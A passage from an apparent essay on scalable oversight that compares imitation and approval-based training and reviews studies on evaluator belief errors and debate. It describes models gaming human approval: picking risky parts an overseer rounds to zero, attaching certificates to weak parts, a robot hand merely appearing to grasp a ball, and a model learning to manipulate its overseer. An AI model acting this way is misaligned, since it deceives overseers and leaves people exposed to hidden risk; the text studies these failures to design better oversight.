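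A simple calculation shows why this matters for the choice of person. Suppose H gives a seriously bad answer to one question in 1,000. A faithful imitation does the same, however long the training lasts. Under approval-based training, suppose instead that one possible answer in 1,000 is bad but looks so good to H that it gets a higher rating than any good answer. If training tries N answers at random and keeps the one with the highest rating, the chance of ending up with a bad one is

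1 − 0.999ᴺ

This is 63 per cent for 1,000 answers and over 99 per cent for 5,000. Now replace H with someone ten times as reliable, who is fooled by only one answer in 10,000. The chance falls to about 10 per cent for 1,000 answers, but is over 99 per cent again for 50,000. Under imitation, a person who is ten times as reliable gives a tenth as many bad answers. Under approval, the better person only forces the search to be ten times longer, and computers can make long searches cheaply. (Real training doesn't pick answers at random, and H's helpers may catch some of the bad ones.)

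Builders might still choose approval because it has advantages. People are often better at recognising a good idea than at having one, so a model trained on approval might find ideas that no human would have thought of. It might also give H more informative help and so improve H's oversight. If a bad idea fails as soon as someone tries it, the builders will notice and can respond. Hubinger worries more about bad ideas whose faults take a very long time to appear, because until then approval will seem to work better than it does.

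He also describes a compromise in which H decides on an answer before seeing the model's, then rates the model's answer by how close it is to H's own. In the ideal case this leads back to HCH. The rating doesn't reward the model for impressing H, but it also doesn't reward it for finding a better answer than H's.

Even under imitation, H's habits can introduce the same problem. Armstrong imagines an H who asks several copies of the model for a plan and stops as soon as one looks good. The next model learns to reproduce the result of this process quickly, so it learns to produce plans that H will accept. After a few more rounds, he suggests, the model could be extremely good at manipulating H. H's natural way of working has added a search for approval to a system that its builders may describe as pure imitation. A manual for H should therefore cover how many plans to ask for and how to choose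 between them.

Armstrong also worries that H might manipulate people on purpose. H might distrust the people who will oversee later, more powerful models, and use the current model to find the phrases most likely to persuade those overseers. H could do this out of a sincere wish to protect everyone, but the next model would still learn from examples of skilled manipulation. Strong convictions, even good ones, can therefore be a disadvantage in a base human.

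### Swapping the person

Suppose H is again the person who rounds small risks to zero. A user asks the tree to design the structure with 1,000 parts and to report the chance that at least one part will fail this year. H normally specifies a standard part, which has a 0.05 per cent chance of failing. Another part costs £10 less and has a 0.09 per cent chance of failing. The table shows what happens under three protocols, first with this H and then with a replacement who doesn't round.

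| Protocol | H who rounds small risks to zero | Replacement who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | Standard parts, with a reported risk of 0% and a true risk of 39% | Standard parts, with a reported and true risk of 39% |
| Imitation with a rule to carry exact figures | Standard parts, with a reported and true risk of 39% | The same |
| Approval-based training | Cheaper parts, with a reported risk of 0% and a true risk of 59% | Standard or safer parts, with the risk reported correctly, unless the model finds another weakness |

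Under plain imitation, the fault appears as often as H commits it. If H rounded only half the time, about 500 parts would count towards the total and the tree would report 22 per cent. Replacing H removes the fault completely, so the fault here depends entirely on the choice of person.

The rule achieves the same result without replacing anyone. It also tolerates some carelessness, since the tree still reports 38 per cent if H forgets the rule for one part in 20. But the builder can write this rule only after discovering the habit. The rule also works only if H will write down "0.05 per cent" when it seems pointless, so it replaces one requirement for H with another that is much easier to meet.

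Approval-based training makes the habit more harmful. H sees that the cheaper parts save £10,000 and believes they add no risk, so the model gets a better rating for recommending them. The model finds risks just below H's cut-off by trying different designs and learning which ones H prefers, even though nobody told it to look for those risks.

The person who replaces H will have faults too. Suppose this person trusts any figure that comes with a supplier's certificate. A model trained by imitation will trust certificates about as often as this person does, but a model trained on approval may learn to include a certificate with every weak part. Replacing H therefore removes one way to win undeserved approval but leaves the incentive to find another. A rule about certificates would help, but the builder would have to keep writing rules as the model found new weaknesses.

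### When H is wrong about what happened

The H who approves the cheaper parts may have good values and be mistaken about the risk. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) analyses this kind of error. One of its examples comes from an experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour.

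In Lang and Forré's model, an evaluator cares about certain features of what the system does. Write λ for how much of a feature is really there, ε for how much the evaluator believes is there, and R for how much they value it. Then, adding up over all the features,

true value = sum of λ × R

rating = sum of ε × R

Suppose H regards each failure as a loss of £1 million. For one cheaper part, λ is 0.0009 and ε is zero, so the true value of the risk is −£900, but H values it at zero. For a standard part, the true value of the risk is −£500. The cheaper part therefore saves £10 and adds £400 of expected loss, but H counts only the saving.

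Lang and Forré suggest interpreting the rating in light of what the evaluator believed. If the builders know that H thought the cheaper parts carried no risk, they should treat H's approval as approval of a risk-free part. They can use H's ratings of larger risks, which H doesn't round, to learn how much H dislikes failures, and then apply that to the real figures. Lang and Forré prove that builders can recover the evaluator's values completely if the evaluator's beliefs are varied enough. This would make the choice of person less important, because builders could correct for a known fault instead of replacing the person.

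The proof assumes that the builders know what H believes, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can model this exactly. It proposes using large AI models to approximate people's beliefs, but the work is theoretical and the proposal is preliminary. Builders would also need to know the real risks, and they may not know them for a completely new design.

People who rate a system's behaviour may also be wrong about what it can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way of training AI systems on people's preferences.) The cliff road is better for a perfect driver. If the person giving feedback wrongly assumes the car will drive perfectly after training, they will prefer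 the cliff road, and the car may learn to take it and go over the edge.

They also calculated how much harm one such mistake can do in a simplified setting, where people give perfectly consistent preferences and the system follows all of them. Let δ be the size of the error in the person's belief about one action, and let γ be how much a reward one step later is worth compared with the same reward now. The total loss is at most

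δ / (1 − γ)

When γ is 0.9, this is ten times the original error, because the system may face the same choice repeatedly. An H in a tree makes similar judgements about helpers whenever H decides whether a copy of the model can safely carry out a difficult plan.

Dandekar and colleagues primed people to hold different beliefs about a system's abilities, which significantly changed which behaviour they preferred. In separate simulations, the researchers found that assuming the system would behave perfectly was often a mistake. Builders write the briefing that H receives, so they can influence H's answers without choosing a different person. But the participants compared examples of behaviour and didn't divide up questions or combine answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much a briefing would affect a whole tree.

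### Google DeepMind's ideal overseer

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind plans to supervise systems more capable than people. It uses "amplified oversight" to mean methods that help a human give feedback on such a system's output. The feedback should be as good as if the human understood all the system's reasons for that output and had unlimited ability to reflect on the right decision.

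Both conditions would help the H who rounds. If H understood that the model had chosen the cheaper parts because H ignores small risks, H would probably object. With unlimited time to reflect, H would probably also add up the risks and notice the mistake. But the conditions improve H's knowledge and thinking without specifying H's values. Two people who disagree on principle about debt could meet both conditions and still give opposite feedback about Alice's loan, and the definition doesn't determine whose feedback the model should learn from.

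Real people also fall well short of these conditions. Shah and colleagues note that tired evaluators may prefer longer answers and people tend to favour responses that match their own views. They warn that people may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions, which is a serious problem for any method that reduces hard questions to simple ones. They suggest avoiding situations where the bias is extreme, or modelling people's biases and correcting for them, much as Lang and Forré propose.

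They put most of their hope in debate between AI systems, and some of the studies they review changed the participants while keeping the general method. One from 2023 found that debate worked when skilled people did the arguing but not when GPT-4 took their place. Other research changed the method instead. People looking for bugs in code found more when they could read a model's criticisms. So both the participants and the protocol can matter. But GPT-4 is much weaker than the models of 2026, and the 2023 study replaced the debaters, not the person whose judgement the system learns from.

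A builder could measure both effects by having several candidates work through the same questions in small trees, once with a manual and once without. Testing candidates under only one protocol could be very misleading. In the structure example, replacing H changes the reported risk by 39 percentage points under plain imitation, but not at all when H has to carry exact figures.
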